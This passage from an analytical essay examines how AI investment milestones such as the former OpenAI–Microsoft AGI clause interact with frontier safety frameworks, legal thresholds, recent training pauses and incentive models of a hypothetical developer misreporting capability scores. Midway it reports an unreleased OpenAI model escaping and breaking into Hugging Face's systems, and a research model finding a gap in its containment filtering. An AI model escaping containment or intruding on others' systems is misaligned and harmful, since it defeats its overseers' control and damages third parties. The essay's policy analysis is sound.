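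Musk withdrew that case and sued again in federal court the same year, with Microsoft as a defendant too. The Decoder expected the definition of AGI to become a central issue, but on 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint that OpenAI had abandoned its non-profit structure (Goldman (2026), *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*) or on whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day (OPB (2026), *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*).

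The verdict therefore gives no guidance on how a court would interpret a contract that depends on AGI. But Musk's first complaint is a warning to anyone drafting one. If a trigger depends on a contested term, an outsider may find a reason to litigate its meaning, even if both parties would rather not.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026, a little over four months after the repeal, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Brockman told reporters that future observers might regard it as the arrival of AGI. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) cites the Washington Post for his remark "I think we're there." He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," though he left readers to decide for themselves whether AGI had arrived.

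A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI loses nothing by using it.

Under the October 2025 terms, the remark could have been expensive for Microsoft. The remark alone would not have been enough, since a president's opinion at a press briefing is hardly a formal declaration, though lawyers might have argued the point. If OpenAI had then made a declaration, the limit on Microsoft's computing power would have ended immediately and the panel would have considered the question. If the panel had agreed, OpenAI could have stopped sharing revenue more than four years before the end of 2030, and Microsoft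 would have lost its rights to OpenAI's research methods at the same time. Microsoft would have kept its shares and its licence to Astra through 2032.

The panel would have had difficulty judging whether a system was AGI, because OpenAI's leaders have described AGI in more than one way. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, relates Astra to the Charter's definition, while Constantin gives OpenAI's definition as systems generally smarter than humans. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Brockman named no definition or test. Test results would not have settled the matter either. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one step to the next. If the pass mark had been 80%, the panel's choice of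 software would have determined the payment.

Astra crossed one of OpenAI's safety thresholds. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety testing, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), and it kept the strongest cyber abilities from ordinary customers. In the view of OpenAI's president, the same model also reached the old contractual milestone. If the AGI clause had still been in force, it would not necessarily have conflicted with the safety delay. The announced terms did not require OpenAI to release a model before declaring it to be AGI, so the company could have sent its case to the panel while holding Astra back for testing.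 A milestone based on sales would have been harder to reconcile with the delay.

### Unworkable or inconvenient

One explanation for the repeal is that the trigger was unworkable. The companies never said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, and The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* found that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not share a definition of AGI. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before he signed a contract that relied on it. By April 2026 OpenAI was giving the idea less weight elsewhere too. The day before the repeal, it published a statement of principles that, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), was more concerned with the present than the Charter had been.

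The other explanation is that the companies dropped the clause because they had a more pressing dispute to settle, over OpenAI's deal with Amazon. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites The Information's report that this dispute set off the talks, and says Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves over a few weeks. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) quotes the analyst David Berry, who thought Microsoft was also reducing its exposure to OpenAI while it worked with Anthropic. By then the companies had revised their contract at least three times since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

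The commercial explanation fits the timing better. AGI had been a vague term since 2019, yet the companies still confirmed the clause in February 2026. The quarrel over Amazon was what changed between then and April. Neither side fought to keep the clause, probably because the term was so vague that Microsoft could not estimate when it might lose its rights and OpenAI could not count on a panel to agree with it. Microsoft may also have wanted the clause gone because AGI no longer seemed remote, but there is no direct evidence for this.

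The exchange supports the commercial reading. OpenAI negotiated much of what a declaration would have given it, including an end to exclusivity and the freedom to sell through other clouds. In return it gave up the chance to stop its payments early. Either it thought a panel was unlikely to verify AGI soon, or it valued that chance less than immediate access to Amazon's customers and a cap on what it owed Microsoft. Safety does not appear in the announced terms. OpenAI had originally kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence so that a non-profit board would control it, and the two companies removed that protection while settling a dispute about cloud sales.

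## What a safety policy requires when a threshold is reached

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of its Preparedness Framework, which was separate from its contract with Microsoft. A reviewer can check such a framework for the same things a lawyer looks for in a milestone clause: the trigger, the evidence, the person who makes the determination, and the consequence. Frameworks are usually vaguer than contracts on these points because a company writes its framework alone, without an investor negotiating the terms.

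Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, published in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2. OpenAI has been rewriting it since August 2026, so anyone relying on its wording may want to check whether it has been replaced.

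### The triggers

OpenAI defines two levels of capability in each area of danger: High, which "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical, which "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm".

A model reaches Anthropic's first threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, which concerns new weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" they require, so that a well-funded team no longer needs to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. OpenAI makes about the same distinction, with its High threshold covering help for a novice with a known weapon and its Critical threshold covering help for an expert with a new one. Google DeepMind's critical capability level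 depends on how much the model's help would add to the expected harm.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's table of thresholds has none. OpenAI's High level, one below Astra's rating, covers a model that can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or can find and exploit useful weaknesses by itself. An investor who paid for skill in finding software flaws would therefore be paying for a capability that OpenAI's framework covers but that has no named threshold in Anthropic's.

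The thresholds for automated AI research are the most likely to resemble a milestone in an investment contract. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, for reasons that plausibly include automation.

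OpenAI's High level for research is a model that helps its researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would, relative to 2024. Its Critical level is a superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version also used a doubling in the pace of progress, measured against 2020–2024. The company merged its research and misalignment thresholds in April 2026 and has added "tracked capability levels" in some areas (Google DeepMind, 2025). A reviewer should compare a contract with the tracked levels as well as the critical ones.

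### What the company must then do

The consequences fall under four headings, and the companies differ most on the last.

- On security, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, and after the research threshold it plans ambitious projects to keep out the best-resourced attackers. Google DeepMind links its thresholds to security levels and added a stricter "Security Level 2+" in April. OpenAI requires security controls from the High level upwards.
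- On release, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. Google DeepMind first reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are manageable. Anthropic runs filters that block dangerous requests about weapons, with exemptions for trusted users.
- On internal use, OpenAI's Critical level requires safeguards during development as well. Google DeepMind extends its safety cases to large-scale use by its own staff once a model is good enough at AI research. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems.
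- On delay, OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level, according to Fortune (2026). Google DeepMind's review comes before a launch and so can hold one up. Anthropic promises to delay only in limited circumstances.

If an investor pays Calder based on revenue, a limit on release reduces Calder's sales. If the investor pays based on the ability of Calder's next model, a limit on internal use does more harm than a limit on release, because Calder's engineers may need the current model to build the next one. Better security costs money but doesn't have to delay either payment.

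### Who decides, and on what evidence

Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, its staff write a Risk Report every three to six months, based on tests and other evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already impose much of the risk.

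Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the research threshold and the redactions would stop a reader from judging the conclusions. The trust can also request a review. The outside reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The policy's governance section contains no such rule for the two people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a milestone payment could enrich either of them.

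The same section gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of "reviewing major contracts" for consistency with the policy. Its only example is a partnership to deploy models, but a multibillion-dollar investment contract is surely major too. An investor could ask whether the officer has read the milestone clause and, if so, at what stage of the negotiation.

At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. It relied on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments, which is far less proof than an investor would want before paying out $5 billion.

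Google DeepMind's process also depends on its own staff. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but calls the governance section thin and finds little accountability to anyone outside the company.

### Promises the company can take back

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment of its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still let the company deploy a model only if it was comfortably below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

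Version 3.0 removed the general commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore split its old promises into plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do and stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. METR used the older version when it counted eight companies with conditions for halting development.

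Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold and also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The delay would last until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. An investor who paid Anthropic for automating AI research well ahead of everyone else would therefore be paying it to reach the situation in which its policy most clearly requires a delay.

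The company may also pause in other circumstances. Anthropic (2026) added a sentence in April clarifying this, and the policy also includes a promise to "strongly consider" a pause in cases it does not list. But an investor could treat a pause that the policy merely permits as a business decision, and might refuse to extend a deadline for it.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. One changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and another strengthened the policy by letting the trust demand outside reviews.

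Many of Anthropic's other plans are public goals rather than firm commitments, though a goal can still have an effect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. Its deadline was 1 January 2027, and it finished in October 2026.

OpenAI has left itself room to follow its competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with Critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, eleven days after it disclosed that Astra might be at the Critical level. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company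 said it was doing so because a document written mostly in 2023 no longer fitted the systems it was building. That is plausible, and some changes may make the framework stricter. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

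A safety policy that is easy to revise poses a risk when the company has a milestone payment. Calder needs its investor's signature to change the contract, but only its own board's approval to move the safety threshold from 80 to 85. If the two conflict a month before a deadline, the safety framework is much easier to amend. A reviewer should therefore record which version was in force when the parties signed and look closely at any later change to a threshold near the milestone.

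### Triggers in law

Legislators have mostly chosen triggers that are easier to measure than capabilities. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

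California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European figure. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must follow the safety framework they publish. If they make a material change to it, they have 30 days to publish the new text and their reasons. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses similar measures of size and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

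SB 53 legally requires a company to follow the safety framework it publishes. California can penalise Calder for ignoring its framework, but Calder can lawfully weaken the framework if it explains why. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the payment Calder is waiting for is $5 billion. An incorrect statement about its compliance could also break the law, so its lawyers have another reason to check before they certify anything to an investor.

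The European rules allow larger fines. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so if Calder had $60 billion in revenue, it could be fined up to $1.8 billion. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done, also commit to developing, selling or using a model only if they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable. The code is voluntary, but a signatory that went ahead after judging the risks unacceptable would have to explain itself to a regulator. The code therefore commits Anthropic to holding back such a model, even though Anthropic removed a similar promise from its own policy.

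A developer's legal duties may be in a different document from its well-known safety policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models regulated by California and the EU, as well as some internal uses in which a model might evade oversight. Anthropic also uses separate compliance documents for requirements that differ from its policy. A lawyer who compares a contract only with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could miss the text that a regulator would enforce.

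### Comparing safety triggers with contract triggers

The table compares these triggers with the four events that release money in AI financing deals. It classifies each overlap as exact (the same measurement), partial (the same ability or resource, measured differently) or only a correlation.

| Safety trigger | Contract pays for model ability | Contract pays for computing capacity | Contract pays for revenue or spending | Contract pays on a listing or other corporate change |
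|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Partial, if the milestone is skill in biology or chemistry | Correlation | Correlation | None |
| Cyberattacks (OpenAI and Google DeepMind) | Partial, if the milestone is programming or finding software flaws | Correlation | Correlation | None |
| Automated AI research | Exact if the contract borrows the framework's test, otherwise usually partial | Correlation | Correlation | None |
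| Training computation above 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Correlation | Partial, because the developer may use the chips for training | Correlation | None |
| Annual revenue above $500 million | Correlation | Correlation | Exact for a revenue milestone, partial for spending | None |

The exact overlap on revenue is the least worrying entry in the table. A developer with a multibillion-dollar revenue target will usually have passed $500 million long before reaching it, so the target gives the developer no new reason to avoid the legal threshold or hurry past it. A partial overlap on automated research is more worrying because it can involve a great deal of money and a serious danger at once. If Amazon's contract with OpenAI included an AGI milestone, that milestone probably belongs in the automated research cell, unless the parties defined AGI by profit.

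The correlations still matter if the contract has a deadline, because a limit on release can delay sales. The last column is empty because no threshold depends on a listing, although a company preparing to sell shares has reasons to avoid announcing a long delay.

### How long recent delays lasted

Astra provides the best evidence of how crossing a threshold affects a developer's business. After its finding in August, OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, and put its largest training run on hold. It released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the finding. The threshold delayed the release by four weeks if Astra was otherwise ready to sell on the day of the finding, and by less if it still needed other work. OpenAI's limits on Astra's cyber abilities may have reduced sales for longer.

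Even this case had more than one cause. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company said was not Astra, had escaped and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk.

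OpenAI now requires new monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. According to Constantin, the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed. If the supply of chips stays the same, it could extend a 60-day run to 72 days, a delay about as long as a pause that would be reported in the news.

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering that was supposed to keep it off the internet, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the pause that followed, in which the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI paused because containment had failed, not because a model had reached a capability threshold. The repair took eleven days, and the same kind of failure could happen to a model below every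 threshold.

Anthropic's delay was longer and had a different cause. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees out of the teams that build its models, in addition to the dozens it had already moved to safety and security work.

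Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company separately paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. For a developer with a revenue milestone, this second pause could cost more than the delay in training, because a finished model earns nothing from the public until it goes on sale.

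Anthropic's policy did not require it to do either of these things. As recently as August, the company had argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a complete halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". But he wants the law to block models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Such a law would restore something like the promise Anthropic removed in February and extend it to the company's competitors.

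Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". This matters for contracts too, because a clause that excused only the delays a safety framework requires might have covered OpenAI's pause in August, but probably not the one in September or Anthropic's in November.

These delays ranged from eleven days to at least six weeks. The length of a delay matters much less than whether the contract allows the payment to come later too. Suppose Calder can borrow at 10% a year. If a six-week delay only postpones its $5 billion, the wait costs it about $58 million in interest, plus any lost sales. If the same delay makes Calder miss the investor's deadline, it could lose the whole $5 billion.

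The six-week estimate is probably too short for the most demanding thresholds, because it comes from cases in which the company itself decided when to resume. Anthropic recommends that developers past the automated-research threshold have security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers, including those backed by leading states. A company that had to meet that standard before resuming could wait many months.

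Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay. Its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's price is weak evidence, since the rise may have reflected other news or a belief that a six-week delay made little difference. Ordinary shareholders also still own their shares if a model is late, whereas an investor with a conditional commitment may be free to withhold its money.

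## Working out which way the payments push

A score of 80 out of 100 triggers both Calder's payment and its safeguards. Whether Calder would rather exaggerate its score or hide it depends on three amounts of money. The amounts used here are invented, but a reviewer can replace them with real ones.

The payment, M, is $5 billion. For now, we count all of it as gain, which would be nearly true if Calder held a one-cent warrant. The safeguards cost $1.5 billion (C), including any sales Calder loses while putting them in place. Moving the reported score by d points costs $0.1 billion × d², so one point costs $100 million, three points cost $900 million and ten cost $10 billion. The cost rises steeply because a small shift requires only choosing favourable test conditions, while a large one requires forged results and many people willing to keep quiet.

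### One test for both purposes

If a single score settles both questions, reporting an 80 brings Calder $5 billion and costs it $1.5 billion, a net gain of $3.5 billion. Exaggerating a lower score is profitable as long as the shift costs less than that:

d < √((M − C) / 0.1) = √35 ≈ 5.9 points

Calder would therefore report an 80 for any model whose true score is between about 74.1 and 80. The investor would pay for an ability the model doesn't have. The public would suffer little harm, because the false 80 would also trigger the safeguards, somewhat before the model needs them.

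If the payment is only $1 billion, reaching 80 leaves Calder $0.5 billion worse off, so it has a reason to stay below the line. If its model's true score is 82, reporting a score just under 80 costs slightly more than $0.4 billion and saves $0.5 billion. Calder gains almost $0.1 billion by hiding a dangerous ability, and underreporting is profitable for any true score from 80 up to about 82.2.

The direction of the push depends only on whether M is larger than C. The cost of shifting a score, which is by far the hardest of the three amounts to estimate, affects only how far Calder will go. If that cost were a tenth of the figure used here, Calder would still exaggerate, but by up to 18.7 points instead of 5.9.

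### Separate tests

Suppose instead that the investor and the safety reviewer use different tests, and that shifting the score costs Calder the same on either one. Reporting an 80 to the investor no longer triggers the safeguards, so Calder can gain up to the full $5 billion by exaggerating, which makes it worth raising that score by up to √50, or 7.1 points. Reporting a low score to the safety reviewer no longer forfeits the payment, so Calder can save $1.5 billion by understating, which makes it worth lowering that score by up to √15, or 3.9 points.

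| True score | One test, $5 billion payment | One test, $1 billion payment | Separate tests, $5 billion payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Honest; no payment, no safeguards | Honest; no payment, no safeguards | Reports 80 to the investor; payment, no safeguards |
| 78 | Reports 80; payment and early safeguards | Honest; no payment, no safeguards | Reports 80 to the investor; payment, no safeguards |
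| 82 | Honest; payment and safeguards | Reports just under 80; no payment, no safeguards | Reports just under 80 to the safety reviewer; payment, no safeguards |
| 84 | Honest; payment and safeguards | Honest; payment and safeguards | Honest; payment and safeguards |

The main concern is the model that scores 82. With one test and a large payment, Calder reports the score, collects the money and builds the safeguards, because a score low enough to avoid the safeguards would also lose it the payment. With separate tests, Calder collects the money and skips the safeguards, which leaves it about $1.1 billion better off than if it had reported honestly.

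Separating the thresholds as well makes this worse. If safeguards are required at 75 and the payment is due at 80, a developer whose model really scores 77 gains by reporting 80 to the investor and just under 75 to the safety reviewer. Shifting both scores costs about $1.3 billion, while the money gained and safeguards avoided are worth $6.5 billion. Starting the safeguards earlier is still good practice, but somebody should then compare the results given to the investor with those given to the safety reviewer.

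### Counting all the money

M rarely equals the headline sum. If the $5 billion is a tranche, Calder must give the investor shares in return. If those shares are worth $4.5 billion, Calder gains only $0.5 billion. That is less than the safeguards cost, so Calder would understate a score by up to 3.2 points. A contract that appears to reward high scores can therefore leave the developer with a reason to report low ones. But a company about to run out of cash would value the tranche at far more than the difference between the cash and the value of the shares.

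C is just as easy to get wrong. If the safeguards also keep the new model off the market during a period when it would have earned $4 billion, they cost $5.5 billion in total, and even a $5 billion gift wouldn't make Calder want to report an 80.

Sometimes the company that runs the test is also the one that pays. Suppose a larger firm has bought Calder and owes the former shareholders $2 billion under a contingent value right if a model scores 80. The payment and the safeguards both give the new owner a reason to report a low score. It loses $3.5 billion by reporting an 80, and would hide up to 5.9 points of ability.

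Several parties may have made promises that depend on the same result. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models an agent who does work for several principals, who pay for results because none of them can observe the work itself. In the model, the agent responds only to the total payment. If five investors have each promised Calder $1 billion for a score of 80, a reviewer who reads only one of the contracts will compare $1 billion with $1.5 billion and expect Calder to hide its ability. Together the contracts are worth $5 billion, which gives Calder a reason to exaggerate its ability.

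In this model, each principal can cancel out the others' offers and substitute its own preferred scheme. A regulator could use a large enough fine to do the same to the offer from Calder's investors, but it would have to know what the investors had promised, and companies often keep their milestones secret.

Principals who act separately may also spend too little on work that benefits them all, because each weighs only its own share of the benefit against the full cost of a stronger incentive. Suppose better security would save each of Calder's five investors $200 million in expected losses, and persuading Calder to provide it would take $300 million. Together the investors would gain $700 million by paying, but any one of them paying alone would lose $100 million. Bernheim and Whinston find this underspending when the agent dislikes risk and some further conditions hold. If the agent is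 indifferent to risk, principals acting separately can do as well as those acting together.

As one remedy, they suggest an intermediary that collects every principal's offer and makes the agent a single offer. Calder's board could do something similar when it sets its executives' pay, but only if no investor can reward them directly. When principals disagree about how an agent should divide its effort, *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes contingent monitoring instead. Under certain assumptions about the agent's attitude to risk, this leads the principals to coordinate their rewards, so the agent no longer has to sacrifice one task to profit from another. For Calder, contingent monitoring might mean that a high score on the investor's test brings a closer inspection of its security.

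### When the direction depends on the score

In practice, payments and safety costs often grow with a model's ability instead of arriving all at once. Suppose one test determines both, and the investor pays $0.2 billion for every point. The next point adds $0.1 billion to the cost of safeguards at a score of 75, $0.2 billion at 80 and $0.3 billion at 85. Calder would then exaggerate a score of 75, report 80 accurately and understate 85.

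Aguirre and Beitia (2014), in *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models*, define incentives as countervailing when an agent's private information determines whether it wants to overstate or understate that information. The idea comes from Sappington and Lewis (1989), who modeled a regulated company that knows its costs better than the regulator does in *Countervailing incentives in agency problems*. In their model, companies with high unit costs have low fixed costs, so a company that overstates its unit cost also understates its fixed costs. Companies want to overstate their unit costs when those costs are low and understate them when they are high.

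A safety reviewer who suspects bias in a case like this can't correct for it by adding two points to every score, because that would further inflate the scores that are already too high. The reports will also cluster near the point where the incentives cancel out. In Sappington and Lewis's model, the regulator does best by offering identical terms to a range of companies in the middle.

### What the sums leave out

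Calder's investor might discover an exaggerated score and recover its $5 billion. If the chance of that is one in five, a false 80 on a shared test is worth $2.5 billion after the cost of safeguards, and the profitable range shrinks from 5.9 points to 5. Damage to Calder's reputation would shrink the range further, especially if the company expects to raise money again.

Legal liability matters more when Calder hides ability, but its effect depends heavily on where Calder operates. With separate tests, understating ability saves $1.5 billion, and California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation hardly changes that. A 50% chance of the $1.8 billion fine Calder could face in Europe would cut the profitable range from 3.9 points to 2.4.

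Customers may be willing to pay for safety, which reduces C. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI model to competing firms, which bear the cost when the AI model gives bad advice or offends someone. Even without liability, the developer has a reason to invest in safety, because it can negotiate a higher fee for a safer model. It may still invest too little, since the firms and their customers keep part of the benefit. Tsoy's analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, where underinvestment is probably worse because most of the people a stolen or misused model could harm are not Calder's customers.

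The sums also treat Calder as a single decision-maker. An executive whose bonus depends on the milestone, and whose budget doesn't pay for the safeguards, has no safeguard costs to weigh against M. A safety engineer who cares about the outcome may refuse to sign a false report, however profitable it would be for the company. Analysts should therefore work out which way the payments push separately for the company and for whoever makes the determination.

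Finally, Calder's investor could write a different contract. *Costly Distortion of Information in Agency Problems* (Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare, 1995) studies an agent that, like Calder, can falsify what it knows at some cost. The principal can always write a contract that gives the agent no reason to falsify, but tolerating some falsification may be cheaper than paying for honesty. An investor is entitled to make that choice with its own money, but the choice is harder to justify when the same falsified score also decides whether the public gets protection.

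### A deadline and work that nobody measures

Calder also chooses how to use its engineers before the test. Its best model scores 76 in October, and the payment expires on 31 December. Moving 100 engineers from security to training would raise its chance of reaching 80 in time from 50% to 60%. If it misses the deadline, it will still reach 80 about three months later, and will then have to pay for the safeguards without receiving the payment. Meeting the deadline is therefore worth the full $5 billion, and the extra 10 percentage points are worth about $500 million, or $5 million for each engineer moved.

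Without the deadline, missing December would only postpone the $3.5 billion net gain. If Calder can borrow at 10% a year, the three-month wait would cost it about $88 million in interest, and a tenth of that is about $9 million. The deadline makes the same transfer of engineers more than fifty times as valuable.

The size of this effect depends on how close Calder is to the threshold. The $5 billion is a cliff payment, meaning that Calder receives all of it for a score of 80 and none for a lower score. If its best model scored 60 in October, Calder would have no realistic chance of earning the payment and little reason to rush. If the model had already scored 81, more training would earn nothing more under the contract. The pressure to take people away from security is strongest as the model approaches the threshold, which is also when they are most needed under the safety framework.

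Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why the security work gets neglected. Their agent divides its attention among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. When one task is rewarded, the agent gives up more by spending time on the rest. They begin with proposals to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The measured task can suffer too. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

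Their example of a builder is closer to Calder's deadline. Contracts for commercial buildings often reward finishing on time, but contracts for remodelling a home seldom do, even though delays are common and can be very disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this is because commercial buyers can specify and check quality, whereas a homeowner can't easily measure attention to detail or helpful advice.

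They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the best contract of the kind they study pays a fixed sum and no bonus. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a special reward. A builder on a fixed fee doesn't mind how that time is divided, so will follow the client's wishes. With a bonus for speed, any hour spent on something else costs the builder money, so the builder attends only to speed and the job loses its value. Calder's security engineers may well work hard for a salary because they care about security, but that doesn't help if their managers move them to another team.

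In less extreme cases some bonus is worthwhile. Leaving out an adjustment for risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula comes to this:

best reward for a unit of measured work = value of that work − (value of a unit of unmeasured work × units displaced)

Suppose a unit of training work is worth $200 million and displaces half a unit of security work. If a full unit of security work is worth $300 million, the reward should be $50 million. If it is worth $500 million, the formula gives minus $50 million, and the investor would do better to discourage training than to pay for it.

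The formula assumes the principal cares about both kinds of work. Calder's investor will count the damage that weak security could do to Calder, but leave out most of the damage to everybody else. If the investor values the security work at $100 million when its true value is $500 million, it will offer $150 million for a unit of training that should earn nothing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe ways to protect unmeasured work without paying for it. An employer can forbid the competing activity, which is how they explain the rigid rules in bureaucracies, where good performance is hard to measure. It can also give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another, so that a strong reward for the measurable tasks doesn't draw attention away from the rest. Calder could keep its security team separate and out of the bonus scheme. That would protect the team's priorities but not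 its headcount or its share of the computing power, unless a rule fixed those as well.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence for this theory comes from ordinary businesses. For example, fast-food franchisees pay at most 10% of their sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants usually have no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom think the chains avoid such incentives because a manager might chase short-term sales and neglect the restaurant's long-term value. The pattern fits their theory but doesn't rule out other explanations.

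More direct evidence that deadlines change behaviour comes from salespeople and executives, whose pay often jumps when they reach an annual target. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found that manufacturers sell more at the end of their financial year and less at the beginning than in the middle, on top of the normal seasonal cycle. An earlier version, *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality*, found substantially lower prices towards the end of the year in many industries, though the discounts could not explain the whole sales pattern.

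Some of those year-end sales would presumably have come a few weeks later anyway, and some reflected extra effort. Company totals can't separate the two, since a slow start to the next year could mean either that customers had already bought or that the sales force was resting. Both shifted timing and extra effort would be a problem for Calder. It might bring forward a test planned for February, so that the safeguards fall due before they are ready, or it might train harder in December and neglect security. If it had already earned this year's payment, it might hold back a strong result until it counted towards the next one.

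### Dressing up results between instalments

Founders who need the next instalment of funding have a reason to make their interim results look better than they are. In Cornelli and Yosha (1997), *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt*, an entrepreneur financed by a plain mixture of debt and shares always does this, so Cornelli and Yosha recommend debt that the investor can convert into shares.

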